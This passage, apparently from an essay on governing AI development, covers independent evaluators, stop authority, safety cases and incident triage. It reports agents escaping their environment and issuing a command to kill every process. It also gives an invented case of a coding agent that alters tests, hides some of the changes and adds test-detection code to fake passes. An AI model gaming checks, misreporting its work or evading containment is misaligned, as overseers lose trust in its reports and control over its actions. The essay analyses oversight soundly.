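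Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who need neither the developer's cooperation nor its money. Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes don't meet that test, since either company could end its arrangement without breaking any law. Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator might pass secrets to a rival. The law could address this by making such leaks an offence, as it does for bank examiners.

### Someone else who can say no

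If a model cheats more than the standard allows, someone has to hold back its release, and the person responsible for the release date is badly placed to do that. Barkett and colleagues recommend a safety organisation that can delay or stop a release and that managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule. They also recommend that every safety objection be written down, answered in writing and passed up by a separate route. Under that rule, Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 would have required a written reply.

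OpenAI's September guidelines include part of this. They provide for written dissents and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist before training goes ahead. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one layer of management does not hold all the power to refuse. Above these executives are the company's Safety Advisory Group, which in OpenAI's November wording "may" review decisions, and a safety committee of the linked foundation's board. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic planned to take high-risk cases to its board and a separate trust, and Google DeepMind to its internal safety councils. In the Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, independent review is compulsory.

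OpenAI has made stopping easier. In August it set a 30-minute limit on clearing serious alerts, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* called the cost of the new controls substantial. OpenAI has also built a control that halts research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese site IT Home. After the September escape, it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

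Outsiders can judge an authority of this kind only by whether it ever refuses something the company badly wants. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a real refusal, but Altman described it as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both favoured shelving it. A harder test would be whether the authority blocks a model that customers love and that cheats only where they can't see it.

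### Making the case afresh for each model

A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a coding agent that sometimes cheats, the developer might argue that the agent cannot edit test files, that reviewers catch most other faked results, and that the remaining errors are easy to reverse. When a new model replaced the old one, the developer would need evidence from the new model for each claim, or a reason why the old evidence still applied. Barkett and colleagues similarly call for positive evidence of safety before each further stage of a staged release.

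Safety cases were developed for systems with clearer limits than an AI agent. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the first step as drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions in which it will operate. Engineers then usually consider harm from intended use and leave sabotage aside. But OpenAI's agents left the environment OpenAI had built for them, and an agent that looks for ways round its safeguards is a saboteur inside the boundary. When Anthropic sketched some safety cases in 2024, it thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible and hoped at best for a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

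Safety cases are also vulnerable to the drift they are meant to prevent. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as paperwork to complete.

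On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later it said it had introduced safety cases. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether these are probing arguments or just forms to fill in, though Transluce's terms give it access to some of the documentation.

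### Choosing what to investigate

Models do odd things constantly, so one reasonable objection is that a company investigating each one would have time for nothing else. Shuttle engineers had the same difficulty. Investigating everything would also make the serious cases harder to spot among the harmless ones.

A developer can use software to count every oddity without investigating each one. A rising count is a reason to look closer. The developer can reserve close study for cases where the model hid something, where its behaviour was unlike anything seen before, or where only luck prevented serious harm. thezvi would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which matches the aviation practice of reporting near misses.

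Staff can easily overlook luck when they grade an incident by its result. In July 2026 OpenAI listed some misconduct that its new monitor had missed and that the company rated low severity. In one case, a model whose commands kept hanging issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out and never ran. The low rating may be right because the damage would have been confined to one computing environment, but the timeout does not justify it.

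Staff should also read a random sample of the alerts they would otherwise ignore. Suppose a monitor raises 20,000 minor alerts in a month and staff have time to read 300. If they choose 300 at random and find nothing serious, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 20,000 are serious. That could still be almost 200 alerts, so the sample mainly shows whether the sorting of alerts into minor and serious is badly wrong.

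### An illustration: the altered test

In this invented example, an AI developer lets its own staff use a new coding agent for a month before release. Before the first trial, the developer writes down that the agent may make unrequested changes to tests in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions and must disclose every such change.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to fix a rounding error in billing software. A test expects 10.05, but the program returns 10.04. The agent changes the test to expect 10.04 and reports that all tests pass. The engineer approves the work, and a colleague happens to spot the change before it reaches customers. The engineer then files a report that includes their own mistake in approving the change. Company rules prevent that mistake from counting against them.

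That afternoon, staff save the full record of the session and make test files read-only for the agent, which they can do without knowing the cause. Over the next few days they search the month's 40,000 sessions and find 60 in which the agent altered a test unasked, including 12 in which it didn't disclose the change. The rate is 1.5 in 1,000, three times that of the previous model and above the written limit. The limit is on how often the agent alters tests, so it applies even though, as someone points out, no customer was affected.

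The team then replays the original session 1,000 times from just before the change, with the test files unlocked. The agent alters the test in 150 replays. The team also searches the training data and finds a batch of tasks in which the agent could edit the tests and was rewarded for passing them.

The decision belongs to the head of safety, who has no responsibility for the release date. She has three options.

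- Fix the fault by repairing those tasks and retraining. This makes sense because the team has found a likely cause, but she will need about 3,000 clean sessions on fresh tasks to show that the rate is below the limit.
- Accept the fault until a fixed date. This would be defensible if the agent had disclosed every change and a person read all of its work.
- Halt all use of the agent. This would be right if the agent found another way to fake a pass once the test files were locked, because the team could then no longer list what to lock.

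Because of the 12 undisclosed changes, she can't release this version, so she orders the retraining. Meanwhile, staff may keep using the agent for six weeks, except on billing software, if a second person reviews its work. She puts this exception in writing, with the original limit, her reasons and her name. The exception ends early if the agent gets new permissions.

In the fourth week, a reviewer finds a line that the agent added to a program. The line detects when a test is running and returns the expected answer. The reviewer removes it and no harm follows. A manager suggests recording it under the existing exception, arguing that it is the same habit. But the exception covers altered test files, and the agent has now faked a pass with those files locked. The head of safety ends the exception that day and halts all use of the agent.
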